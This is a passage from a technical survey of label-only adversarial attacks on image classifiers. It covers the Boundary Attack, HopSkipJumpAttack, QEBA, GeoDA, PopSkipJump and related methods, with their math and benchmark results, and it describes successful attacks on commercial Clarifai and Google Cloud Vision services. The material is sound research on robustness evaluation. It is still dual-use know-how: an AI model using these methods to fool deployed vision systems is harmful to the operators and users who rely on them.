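The Boundary Attack found the smallest perturbations of the four attacks only on CIFAR-10, and by very little. Elsewhere, its perturbations were 12 to 28 per cent longer than the best gradient-based ones, after taking square roots of the squared distances. That is remarkably close for an attack that uses only labels. Its lead over Carlini–Wagner on the ImageNet networks is less impressive than it looks, because Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner with its default settings, and its perturbations there were also clearly larger than DeepFool's.

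In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were longer than Carlini–Wagner's on all three networks tested, by about 16 per cent on MNIST, 5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 32 per cent on VGG-19.

The Boundary Attack needed far more computation than the gradient-based attacks. On ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, DeepFool used about 7 forward passes (predictions) and 37 backward passes (gradients), Carlini–Wagner used 16,000 of each, and the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the Boundary Attack needed about 25 times as much as Carlini–Wagner and about 15,000 times as much as DeepFool. DeepFool also found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack on that network. There is little reason to prefer the Boundary Attack for an undefended network with usable gradients.

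If a remote service takes a tenth of a second to answer each query, an attacker sending one query at a time would need 33 hours to send 1.2 million. The attack produces convincing results much sooner. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a Dalmatian and walked towards a picture of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only the cat, while the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian. An evaluator who wants the smallest perturbation has to run the attack for longer. Foolbox's default settings allow at most 125,000 proposals per image, about a tenth of the passes used on ResNet-50.

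### Distilled networks and commercial classifiers

Defensive distillation makes the gradients of the cross-entropy vanish, but an attacker can still see the label. Brendel and colleagues ran FGSM and the Boundary Attack on ordinary and distilled versions of the same networks. FGSM failed on both distilled networks. With distillation, the Boundary Attack's median squared distance per pixel value rose from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST, and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10.

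They describe the perturbations as fairly similar in size and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. This is a fair description of the MNIST result, where the perturbation became about 8 per cent longer. But the CIFAR-10 figure more than doubled, which corresponds to a perturbation about 50 per cent longer. The distilled network might be somewhat more robust, or its boundary might be harder for a random walk to follow. In either case the perturbation was still tiny, with an L2 length of about 0.2, so the network's apparent immunity to FGSM did not mean it was robust to small perturbations.

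The Boundary Attack was also tested on two commercial classifiers from Clarifai, which recognise more than 500 brands and more than 10,000 celebrities respectively. The attack used only the name that the service returned, and succeeded if the service then returned a different name or none. On a few images, including the Shell and SAP logos, the squared distance per pixel value was around 10⁻⁷, as on the ImageNet networks. On most, it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², a typical change of 3 to 10 per cent of the brightness range, which left slightly visible noise in some images. The trial shows that the method works on a deployed system without knowledge of its design. However, it covered only a few selected images, so it doesn't reliably measure how robust the services were.

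### The Pointwise Attack

The Boundary Attack spreads its changes over the whole image, which suits the L2 norm but not L0, the number of changed pixels. Schott and colleagues therefore designed the Pointwise Attack. It adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the model mislabels the image. It then restores the changed pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration if the label is still wrong. It makes repeated passes until it can restore no more pixels. On MNIST, each pass takes at most 784 queries.

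The restorations greatly reduce the number of changed pixels. On an ordinary MNIST network, salt-and-pepper noise alone changed a median of 44 pixels, and the Pointwise Attack reduced this to 9. On the ABS model, it reduced the median from 182.5 pixels to 22.

The attack is greedy, so the order in which it restores pixels matters. Suppose that changing pixels A and B together flips the label, and so does changing C, D and E together. If the noise has changed all five and the attack restores A first, it can also restore B, because C, D and E still flip the label. It then gets stuck with three changed pixels, although two would have been enough. Schott and colleagues reduced this risk by running the attack ten times.

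Changing one pixel at a time can also help in L2. Schott and colleagues tested a network that first rounds each pixel to black or white, so its label changes only when some pixel crosses 0.5. Its boundary consists of flat faces that meet at right angles, which are hard to follow with small random changes to every pixel. The Boundary Attack's median L2 distance on this network was 3.3, compared with 1.9 for the Pointwise Attack and 0.9 for the best perturbations from all their attacks combined. On an ordinary network, the Boundary Attack reached 1.2, close to the combined best of 1.1. A label-only attack can therefore miss the minimum by a wide margin, even though gradient masking does not affect the attack.

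### Low-frequency noise and other biases

Independent Gaussian noise changes each pixel separately, but neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. Brunner and colleagues replaced it with Perlin noise, a method from computer graphics that produces smooth, cloud-like patterns. They expected smooth perturbations to work better partly because many defences filter out fine-grained noise. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), a similar variant from 2020, which restricts the search to low frequencies, reduces the number of queries.

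They added two more biases. The first is a mask that multiplies the sideways step at each pixel by the current difference |a − x|, so the walk makes larger changes where the two images still differ and barely changes regions where they match. The second uses a gradient from a surrogate model. They remove the gradient's inward or outward part, then combine the remainder g with the random direction r as (1 − w)r + wg, with w usually at most 0.5. A bad surrogate slows the walk but does not stop it, because the random part still explores other directions.

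They tested every combination on 1,000 targeted attacks against an ImageNet network. An attack succeeded if the L2 distance fell below 25.89, the distance that results from changing every pixel value by 0.05. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Biases | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 33 |
| Surrogate gradient | 19 | 38 |
| Mask | 22 | 44 |
| Perlin noise | 31 | 57 |
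| Perlin noise and mask | 46 | 80 |
| All three | 48 | 85 |

The surrogate helped least, probably because it was a poor match for the target. Only 9 per cent of PGD attacks on the surrogate transferred. Surrogates helped more in a 2018 competition where attackers had 1,000 queries per image and Brunner and colleagues used stronger ones. Perlin noise reduced the median L2 distance there from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding surrogate gradients reduced it to 9.5.

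They also attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, whose full list of labels they did not know. This was possible because the Boundary Attack can use any yes-or-no test of the model's output. To make the service label a picture of a person as a bear, they required the top label to contain the word "bear" and no label to contain words such as "face" or "person". The attack produced such an image after 346 queries, though the changes were still visible.

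These experiments measure progress within a small budget, and a bias that speeds up the early walk may prevent it from reaching the minimum. If the nearest adversarial image differs from the original in fine detail, a walk restricted to smooth patterns can't reach it.

### Learning which pixels to change

Dong and colleagues let the attack learn its own noise distribution. Their evolutionary attack gives each coordinate its own variance, which together form a diagonal covariance matrix. After each accepted step z, drawn with overall scale σ, it updates a running record p of successful directions and then the variance cᵢ of each coordinate:

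p ← 0.99p + √(0.01 × 1.99) · z/σ

cᵢ ← 0.999cᵢ + 0.001pᵢ²

If accepted steps repeatedly move a coordinate in the same direction, pᵢ grows, and later proposals vary that coordinate more. Each proposal changes 5 per cent of the coordinates, and those with larger variances are more likely to be chosen. Keeping a full covariance matrix, which would also record how coordinates vary together, would take too much memory and computation.

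The attack draws its noise on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 pixels and enlarges it smoothly to the full 112 by 112. It then moves a fraction μ of the distance towards the original. It multiplies μ by exp(P − 1/5), where P is the recent success rate, so μ shrinks when fewer than one proposal in five succeeds and grows when more do.

The table compares it with the Boundary Attack on SphereFace, a face recognition model. Both attacks tried to make the model classify two photographs of the same person as showing different people. The figures are mean squared changes per pixel value, in units of 10⁻⁶, averaged over 500 pairs.

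| Queries | Boundary Attack | Evolutionary attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 1,600 |
| 5,000 | 9,300 | 89 |
| 10,000 | 700 | 34 |
| 100,000 | 19 | 13 |

After 5,000 queries, the evolutionary attack's perturbations were about a tenth as long in L2 as the Boundary Attack's, but after 100,000 they were only about 17 per cent shorter. Its advantage is therefore mostly speed, although the Boundary Attack may not have converged by then.

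The learned covariance contributed little to this. Without the learned variances or the coarse grid, and with every coordinate changing at once, the error after 10,000 queries was 260 in the same units. Learning the variances reduced it to 240, and using them to choose which coordinates to change reduced it to 170. Adding the coarse grid, which completes the attack, reduced it to 34. With an even coarser grid of 15 by 15, the attack also converged quickly but left relatively large perturbations, as one would expect when the search is restricted to smooth patterns.

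### Attack programs found by search

Fu and colleagues kept the accept-or-reject loop but had a computer search for the rule that generates proposals. Their system, AutoDA, built random programs of up to 20 operations from ten basic ones, such as adding vectors and computing their lengths. It generated about 125 billion programs and rejected any that did not use all their inputs or failed to move closer to the original in ten trial cases. AutoDA tested the 0.028 per cent that passed on a small network that distinguishes aeroplanes from cars and can process more than 60,000 images per second on one GPU.

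The best program uses 10 operations, against 20 for the Boundary Attack in the same language. After algebraic simplification, it moves sideways by δd and inwards by δ²d, which reduces the distance by a fraction of about δ²/2. A single adjustable number therefore controls both steps. The search found this relation between the steps without anyone building it in. It is the best possible trade-off for the flat boundary described earlier, because at any given success rate the inequality allows the largest cut in distance when ε = δ²/2.

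The formula also explains a problem Fu and colleagues had on ImageNet. The program multiplies raw Gaussian noise by an adjustable setting, so δ grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. At the original setting of 0.01, δ would be about 5 for a 299 by 299 pixel image, and the inward step would overshoot the original image. They reduced the setting to 0.001.

On four networks, the two best discovered programs clearly beat the Boundary Attack, the evolutionary attack and Sign-OPT with fewer than 5,000 queries. Sign-OPT, which searches over directions, caught up with more queries. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, the success rates after 20,000 queries were 43 per cent for the Boundary Attack, 49 for the evolutionary attack, 57 for both discovered programs and 60 for Sign-OPT. An attack succeeded if it found a perturbation with an L2 length below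 1. On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues compared the basic methods, so they turned off the evolutionary attack's coarse grid, which provides most of its speed.

In *L-AutoDA*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the random search with a language model, GPT-3.5. The model wrote ten candidate programs, then combined and modified the best ones over 20 generations. Guo and colleagues scored each candidate by the average distance it reached on eight images after 8,000 queries. They then tested the best candidate on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, counting an L2 distance below 0.5 as a success.

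| Queries | Boundary Attack: median distance | Success | L-AutoDA: median distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.74 | 14.7% | 1.53 | 0.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 26.2% | 0.59 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 65.5% | 0.29 | 80.3% |

The new program had the lower median distance throughout but almost no successes before 10,000 queries. Its distances varied little between images, so at 5,000 queries nearly all of them were still just above the threshold, while the Boundary Attack had already got below it on the easiest quarter of images. The late improvement is also consistent with how Guo and colleagues selected the program, since they scored candidates only after 8,000 queries. Their prompt supplied the two images, the noise, the step-size control and a list of suitable operations, although they describe the program as generated entirely from scratch.

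All of these walks make little use of failed proposals. The evolutionary attack updates its variances only after a success, and the others use failures at most to adjust the step size. *Aha Adaptive History Driven Attack for Decision Based Black Box Models* (2021) criticises the Boundary Attack for relying on random sampling and ignoring information from earlier queries. A rejected proposal shows that one direction leads back across the boundary, and many rejections together indicate the boundary's orientation.

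## Estimating the direction of the decision boundary from labels

HopSkipJumpAttack, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019, uses information from rejected images as well as accepted ones. The attacker finds a point on the decision boundary, submits many slightly shifted copies of it, and uses their labels to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary that points into the misclassified region.

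### One iteration of HopSkipJumpAttack

Call the original image x and the current misclassified image a. Iteration t has four steps:

1. Run a binary search on the line between a and x to find a point b that is just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
2. Draw B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and submit b + δuᵢ for each. Let φᵢ be 1 if the attack succeeds at that point and −1 if it doesn't. The estimate of the normal is g = (1/B) Σ φᵢuᵢ, rescaled to a vector v of length 1.
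3. Move to b + ξv, where ξ is the distance from b to x divided by √t. If the new point has the original label, halve ξ until it doesn't.
4. Run a new binary search from there towards x, which also starts the next iteration.

The average works because the label of a shifted copy depends mostly on whether its direction points across the boundary or back. Multiplying by φᵢ reverses the directions that point back, so all the terms point across. Their components along the boundary are random and tend to cancel.

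Step 3 usually increases the distance from x, but it also moves the point deeper into the misclassified region, which leaves room to move towards x in step 4.

The first iteration uses 100 directions and iteration t uses 100√t, so the estimates improve as the attack goes on. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 pixel values, 20,000 queries are enough for just over 40 iterations. A model can process most of these queries in parallel batches, whereas each step of the Boundary Attack depends on the result of the previous one.

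A version for the L-infinity norm moves every pixel by ξ according to the sign of v, and its binary search clips each pixel to within a shrinking distance of its original value.

### The size of the probes and the baseline

If δ is too large, the boundary may bend within the range of the probes. If δ is too small, the probes may all land on the same side, because the binary search never puts b exactly on the boundary. In an image with d pixel values, a random step of length δ typically moves only δ/√d along the normal.

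Chen and colleagues set δ to D/d, where D is the distance from x to a, and continue the binary search until its error is below D/d^1.5. That bound equals δ/√d, which is how far a probe typically moves along the normal. The search takes about 15 queries on MNIST and 26 on ImageNet.

They also proved a bound on the bias that δ causes. The cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

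1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where S is the function that is positive when the attack succeeds and L limits how fast its gradient changes. With δ = D/d, the dimension cancels, and the bias shrinks as the attack approaches the original image.

Even so, b may be far enough from the boundary to make the labels uneven. If 90 of 100 probes succeed, the plain average contains 90 positive terms and 10 negative ones, and the sideways parts cancel poorly. The attack therefore subtracts the mean label φ̄ before averaging:

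g = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)uᵢ.

In this example φ̄ is 0.8, so each successful probe gets a weight of 0.2 and each failed one gets −1.8. This baseline leaves the expected direction unchanged. Chen and colleagues proved that it lowers the variance when the mean label's distance from zero exceeds a threshold on the order of 1/√B. In tests on a CIFAR-10 network, it helped most when δ was badly chosen.

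### What the convergence theorem covers

For the L2 norm and a step size of ‖b − x‖/t^q, the cosine of the angle between the perturbation b − x and the boundary's normal provably converges to 1, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as t^(q−1).

A perturbation perpendicular to the boundary is a stationary point of the distance, but not necessarily the global minimum. Suppose one misclassified region begins at distance 1 from the image and another begins at distance 3 in a different direction. An attack that starts in the second region can settle at distance 3, where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, and never reach the first.

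The theorem also assumes only two classes, that S is smooth with a nonzero gradient on the boundary, and that the attacker knows this gradient exactly. It requires q to be strictly between ½ and 1, but the attack uses q = ½ and an estimated gradient. The theorem therefore motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that the actual attack converges. The evidence for the step size comes from experiments on a CIFAR-10 network, where dividing by √t worked better than dividing by t, not shrinking the step, or using a fixed length.

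### How dimension limits the estimate

The accuracy of an estimate is easiest to calculate when the probes are perpendicular to one another and the boundary is flat. For q such probes, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true direction:

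E[cos²] = (2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d.

To see why, let n be the true unit normal. The labels make every term point across the boundary, so the cosine is the sum of the |n·uᵢ| divided by √q. Squaring this sum gives q terms (n·uᵢ)², which average 1/d each, and q(q − 1) products of two different terms, which average 2/(πd) each. Adding them and dividing by q gives the formula.

With 200 probes, the root-mean-square cosine is 0.40 on MNIST, where d is 784, but only 0.03 on ImageNet, where d is 150,528. The estimate is about 66 degrees from the true normal on MNIST and more than 88 degrees from it on ImageNet. Matching the MNIST accuracy on ImageNet would take about 38,500 probes. Even with as many probes as pixel values, the cosine would be only about 0.80, because a label gives only the sign of each n·uᵢ, not its size.

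HopSkipJumpAttack draws its directions independently, so they are not exactly perpendicular. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) derives an approximation for this case, which gives 0.37 on MNIST and again 0.03 on ImageNet.

A flat boundary shows how much this matters. Let its nearest point be at distance h from x, and let b be on it at distance D. If v has cosine c with the normal, one step of length ξ followed by the binary search brings the distance to about

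h√(D² + ξ² + 2ξhc)/(h + ξc).

With h = 0.5 and D = 10, a first step of length 10 reduces the distance to about 1.6 when c is 0.40, but only to 8.8 when c is 0.03. The smaller reduction is still useful progress for a few hundred queries. A poor estimate helps because its small component along the normal adds up over a long step.

### Results on undefended models

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJumpAttack with the Boundary Attack on 100 images from ImageNet and 1,000 each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives median L2 distances.

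| Data and goal | Boundary Attack, 1,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 1,000 | Boundary Attack, 5,000 | HopSkipJump, 5,000 | Boundary Attack, 20,000 | HopSkipJump, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 6.14 | 2.46 | 5.45 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | 2.78 | 0.56 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, targeted | 7.83 | 2.53 | 5.91 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
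| ImageNet ResNet, untargeted | 36.86 | 9.75 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 2.71 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet, targeted | 87.49 | 71.99 | 82.91 | 38.79 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

On MNIST, HopSkipJumpAttack and the Boundary Attack end up with perturbations of almost the same size, so HopSkipJumpAttack's advantage there is mainly speed. On the larger images, its perturbations are still much smaller after 20,000 queries. Its advantage is bigger under L-infinity. On CIFAR-10, about 70 per cent of its untargeted perturbations were within 8/255 after 1,000 queries, a rate that the Boundary Attack reached only after 20,000.

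The gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack reached an average targeted L2 distance of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. HopSkipJumpAttack's median of 0.21 on CIFAR-10 compares well, although a few difficult images can raise an average without affecting a median. On ImageNet, its median of 10.95 is more than ten times the Carlini–Wagner average, and the difference between medians and averages can't explain a gap that large. Chen and colleagues also note that the untargeted attack on ImageNet matches targeted Carlini–Wagner after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but this comparison favors HopSkipJumpAttack because untargeted attacks are easier.

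Dimension explains some of the difficulty on ImageNet, and the starting point may explain more. A targeted attack starts from an arbitrary image of the target class, which Chen and colleagues suspect can trap it in a bad local minimum. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) uses edge information from the target-class image to bring that image closer to the original while keeping the target label. When the query budget was small, the method needed nearly 70 per cent fewer queries than earlier attacks, and its output can serve as a better starting point for the attacks described here.

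### Results on defended models

Chen and colleagues also attacked three defended MNIST classifiers. Defensive distillation again offered little protection. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 86 per cent of images after 1,000 queries and 99 per cent after 50,000.

The second defence, region-based classification, classifies an input by majority vote over random points in a cube around it. After 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 82 per cent of images within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 and 93 per cent within an L2 distance of 3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it was comparable to a white-box attack tailored to the defence. But the random votes made the binary search unstable, so Chen and colleagues had to stop it earlier, at a tolerance of 0.01.

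The third classifier was the Madry MNIST network. At a limit of 0.3, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 11.0 per cent of images after 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4 per cent for the basic iterative method, a gradient-based attack similar to PGD. This put the network's robust accuracy at 87.6 per cent, close to the 88 per cent that Schott and colleagues found by combining many attacks. The label-only attack gave the tighter bound here, but both results suggest that most of the network's robustness at this limit is real.

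The attack depends on querying points near the boundary. Chen and colleagues suggest that a defender could restrict such queries, or add an "unknown" class for inputs that the model classifies with low confidence.

### Sampling from a smaller subspace

Later attacks make the estimate more accurate by making assumptions about the boundary's normal or shape. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) assumes that much of the gradient lies in a small subspace and draws all the probes from it. The attack otherwise follows HopSkipJumpAttack.

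They tried three subspaces. The first contains small random images enlarged by smooth interpolation, and the second contains only low-frequency patterns. For the third, they computed gradients on the attacker's own reference models and kept the directions in which these gradients vary most.

Suppose the subspace has n dimensions and contains a fraction ρ of the gradient's length. With B probes, the expected cosine is at most about ρ√(B/n), compared with √(B/d) for the full space. The subspace therefore improves the estimate by a factor of ρ√(d/n). A random subspace brings no benefit because its ρ is about √(n/d), which makes this factor about 1.

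In experiments by Li and colleagues, a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions contained half of the gradient's length. By the formula, drawing 100 probes from this subspace on ImageNet raises the cosine from about 0.02 to 0.04. Li and colleagues report about 0.06, which exceeds their own upper bound of 0.052.

The assumption that gradients are smooth fails at the edges of objects. In *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) checked how often neighbouring pixels had gradients of the same sign in 50 ImageNet photographs. The signs agreed less often as the difference between the pixel values grew. Their attack therefore smooths each random probe only between neighbouring pixels with similar values, so the probe can still change sharply across edges.

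They also reuse estimates from earlier iterations, but only those whose boundary points are close to the current one, because successive gradients in HopSkipJumpAttack were not very similar during the first 50 steps and became increasingly similar later.

### Assuming a nearly flat boundary

*GeoDA* (Rahmati et al., 2020) relies on earlier evidence that the decision boundaries of deep networks curve little near natural images. If the boundary is flat, the shortest L2 perturbation from an image x is parallel to the boundary's normal. GeoDA estimates the normal at a boundary point from the labels the model assigns to random perturbations of that point. It then discards the old perturbation and searches from x along the estimated normal for a new boundary point. Because the boundary is only nearly flat, GeoDA repeats the process at each new boundary point.

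If a flat boundary is at distance h, a direction whose cosine with the boundary's normal is c meets it at distance h/c. With h = 0.5 and c = 0.40, GeoDA reaches a distance of 1.25 in one iteration, which is better than the 1.6 that HopSkipJumpAttack reached from a starting distance of 10. With c = 0.03, GeoDA reaches only 16.7, which is farther than that starting distance. GeoDA therefore needs a good estimate of the direction, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack can use a poor one because it adds the estimate to the existing perturbation.

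GeoDA can improve its estimate by drawing probes from a low-frequency subspace or favouring a direction from a surrogate model. Rahmati and colleagues also work out how to divide the queries between iterations. For L-infinity perturbations, GeoDA moves along the sign of the estimated normal, which is the best direction for a flat boundary.

They prove that the L2 version converges to the minimal perturbation if the boundary's curvature is bounded. This claim is stronger than Chen and colleagues', but it depends on the local geometry. If the boundary consists of several separate, gently curved pieces, the attack may miss a closer piece.

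### Searching in a plane

Another group of attacks searches within a two-dimensional plane that contains the original image, the current misclassified image and one other direction. The plane reduces the problem to choosing an angle. On a flat boundary, the nearest boundary point in the plane is at a distance of about

h/√((h/D)² + c²),

where c is the cosine between the extra direction and the normal. With h = 0.5 and D = 10, an estimated normal with c = 0.03 gives a distance of 8.6. A random direction on ImageNet typically has c = 0.0026 and reduces the distance by only 0.13 per cent, though it costs far fewer queries to try.

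SurFree saves queries by treating the boundary as flat and trying many directions instead of estimating the normal. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) report in *Back in Black* that it can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer.

*Triangle Attack* (2021) also avoids estimating the normal. It picks a random plane and builds a triangle in it, with the original image and the current misclassified image as two of the corners. The law of sines gives the distance from the original to the third corner, so the attacker can choose angles that put this corner closer to the original than the current image is, then check its label. The current image doesn't have to lie on the boundary, so the attack needs no queries for a binary search.

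The Tangent Attack keeps HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate of the normal but moves to a tangent point chosen to make the next perturbation as short as possible.

*CGBA* (2023) also estimates the normal, but searches along a semicircle whose diameter is the line from x to the current boundary point b. If this line has length D, a point on the semicircle at an angle θ from it, measured at x, is at distance D cos θ from x. Every other point on the semicircle is therefore closer to x than b is, so any misclassified point among them is an improvement, even if the boundary is curved. If the boundary is straight in the plane of the semicircle, the semicircle passes through the boundary point in that plane nearest to x, because the lines from any point on the semicircle to x and b meet at a right angle. The variant CGBA-H handles strongly curved boundaries.

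*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) combines the current direction with the estimated normal, weighted by k. Increasing k from zero first shortens the distance to the boundary and then lengthens it. A binary search finds the k at which the distance returns to its initial value, and the attack uses two thirds of that k. This kind of rule is reasonable because, on a flat boundary, the best direction bisects the angle between two directions with equal distances. The two-thirds factor was found by experiment and has not been proved optimal. Wang and colleagues also add a way to detect and escape local optima, and report better results than earlier attacks on most of the datasets and models they tested.

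### Recent comparisons

Xu and colleagues tested many of these attacks on Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels. The table gives mean L2 distances. In this comparison, only QEBA and CGBA-H sampled from a subspace, and GeoDA had no targeted version.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 | Swin, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
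|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 | 45.86 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Tangent Attack | 42.23 | 11.69 | 17.32 | 46.73 | 10.51 | 12.89 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 23.15 | 34.28 | 13.06 | 18.73 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | – | 36.92 | 19.12 | – |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 | 31.11 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 11.56 | 29.24 | 7.81 | 10.83 |

The subspace appears to matter more than the geometry of the search. QEBA is essentially HopSkipJumpAttack with a subspace, but its mean distance on Inception-v4 after 10,000 untargeted queries was less than a third of HopSkipJumpAttack's. CGBA-H, which adds the plane search, did slightly better than QEBA after 2,000 queries and slightly worse later. Using a subspace helped less on Swin, perhaps because less of that model's gradient lies in smooth patterns.

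GeoDA's results fit the h/c estimate. Since c grows with the square root of the number of probes, five times as many queries should reduce the distance by a factor of about 2.2. The distance fell by a factor of 2.1 on Inception-v4 and 1.9 on Swin. HopSkipJumpAttack's distance fell by a factor of about four over the same range, and on Swin it ended up smaller than GeoDA's.

Xu and colleagues' own attack, a ray search, reached the lowest targeted distances after 20,000 queries: 7.38 on Inception-v4 and 3.79 on Swin.

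*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted L-infinity attacks. After 5,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation limit of 0.03, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 52 per cent of images, the Tangent Attack on 51 per cent, and Bounce, a newer geometric attack, on 70 per cent. Bounce's advantage didn't carry over to ImageNet's larger images. There, the three attacks succeeded on 36, 33 and 29 per cent respectively, even though each pixel could change by up to 0.2, a fifth of its range.

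On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, all three attacks succeeded on only about 1 per cent of images. HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 per cent between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Yuan and colleagues' ray search reached 5.7 per cent, so part of the network's apparent robustness came from the attacks getting stuck.

### Classifiers with random labels

HopSkipJumpAttack assumes that the same image always gets the same label. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues broke this assumption by randomly changing 5 per cent of an MNIST classifier's output labels. The attack's median distance rose from 0.006 to 0.022 in their units. With 10 per cent changed, it rose to 0.036.

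The binary search is the step most vulnerable to wrong answers, because a single one sends it into the wrong half of the line with no way to recover. If each yes-or-no answer is wrong with probability 0.05, a search of 15 queries has a 54 per cent chance of at least one error, and a search of 26 queries has a 74 per cent chance. The average over random directions is much less sensitive to errors. An error rate of ε multiplies the useful part of the average by 1 − 2ε, so at 5 per cent the attacker needs only about 23 per cent more probes for the same accuracy.

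PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It assumes that the probability of the original label changes along the line as an S-shaped curve with an unknown centre, steepness and noise level. After each answer, it updates its estimates of all three and queries the point that should be most informative. It stops once another query would save less than one query in the next step. It then uses the estimated noise to calculate how many probes it needs to match the accuracy that HopSkipJumpAttack would have without noise.

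PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes, about 200 times as long on MNIST. When labels are random, two points very close to the boundary return almost the same mix of labels, so tiny probes give little information. On ordinary classifiers, longer probes barely changed the final distance, so the probe size that Chen and colleagues derived from their bias bound seems smaller than necessary on these models.

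With 5 or 10 per cent of the labels changed, PopSkipJump's median distance stayed at 0.006. HopSkipJumpAttack, with every query repeated three times and the majority label taken, had median distances of 0.007 and 0.013 respectively, and used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tested PopSkipJump against randomised defences on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. These defences switched off random neurons, added Gaussian noise to the input, or randomly cropped and resized it. PopSkipJump found perturbations about as small as those HopSkipJumpAttack found on the same networks without the defences, although at high noise levels it could need a million queries for one image.

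They conclude that the defences add almost no robustness to decision-based attacks. This holds for the location of the boundary, which they define as the points where the original and adversarial labels are equally likely. An input perturbed just to the boundary will often still get the right label on a single run, so an attacker who needs a reliable error has to perturb it further.

### Unknown preprocessing

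Deployed systems often round, resize or crop an image before classifying it. An attacker can treat the whole system as one classifier, because it still returns a label for every input. But this preprocessing removes some changes to the input, and an attacker who doesn't know which ones will waste queries on them.

Rounding can hide HopSkipJumpAttack's small probes. For an ImageNet photograph at distance 10, the recommended probe has length 10/150,528 and changes each pixel value by about 0.0000002. A system that stores pixels in 8 bits rounds them to multiples of 1/255, or about 0.004. Each probe would push only about five of the 150,528 values across a rounding threshold, so the labels would provide almost no information about the rest of the image. One remedy is to use longer probes, like those in PopSkipJump. A probe of length 0.8 or so would change roughly a third of the values.

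The attack can still work when rounding is severe. Chen and colleagues tested it on an MNIST classifier that turns each pixel black or white and passes the result to a random forest, a vote among many decision trees. With the threshold at 0.5, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median L2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000. With the threshold at 0.1, about 96 per cent of perturbations were within a distance of 3 after 1,000 queries, since slight brightening can turn a black pixel white.

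When a service shrinks images before classifying them, the full-size input has dimensions that don't affect the label. Suppose it shrinks colour photographs from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224. The attacker can change 3 million pixel values, but the label depends on only 150,528 combinations of them. With probes drawn from all 3 million dimensions, 200 probes give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.007, instead of the 0.03 they would give at 224 by 224. An attacker who knows the resizing method can get back to 0.03 by drawing probes from the smaller space, which contains the whole gradient. An attacker who doesn't know it can still use smooth, low-frequency probes, which mostly survive shrinking.

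Cropping is easier to handle. Pixels outside the crop cannot affect the label, so changing them enlarges the perturbation for no benefit. The attacker can restore a strip along the edge to its original values and submit the result. If the label is still wrong, the attacker has a smaller adversarial perturbation, whether or not the system crops that strip.

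## Searching over directions for the nearest boundary

Ray-search attacks keep the original image x fixed and search over the directions that lead away from it. For a direction θ, let f(θ) be the distance from x to the first adversarial point along it:

f(θ) = inf{λ > 0 : label(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ label(x)}.

If the ray leaves the range of valid images before the label changes, f(θ) is infinite. In a targeted attack, the label must change to the chosen one.

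Minimising f is equivalent to the original problem, so it is no easier in the worst case. Any adversarial perturbation δ lies on the ray in its own direction, so f(δ) is at most ‖δ‖. Conversely, each finite f(θ) is the length of a perturbation that reaches the boundary. The two problems therefore have the same minimum.

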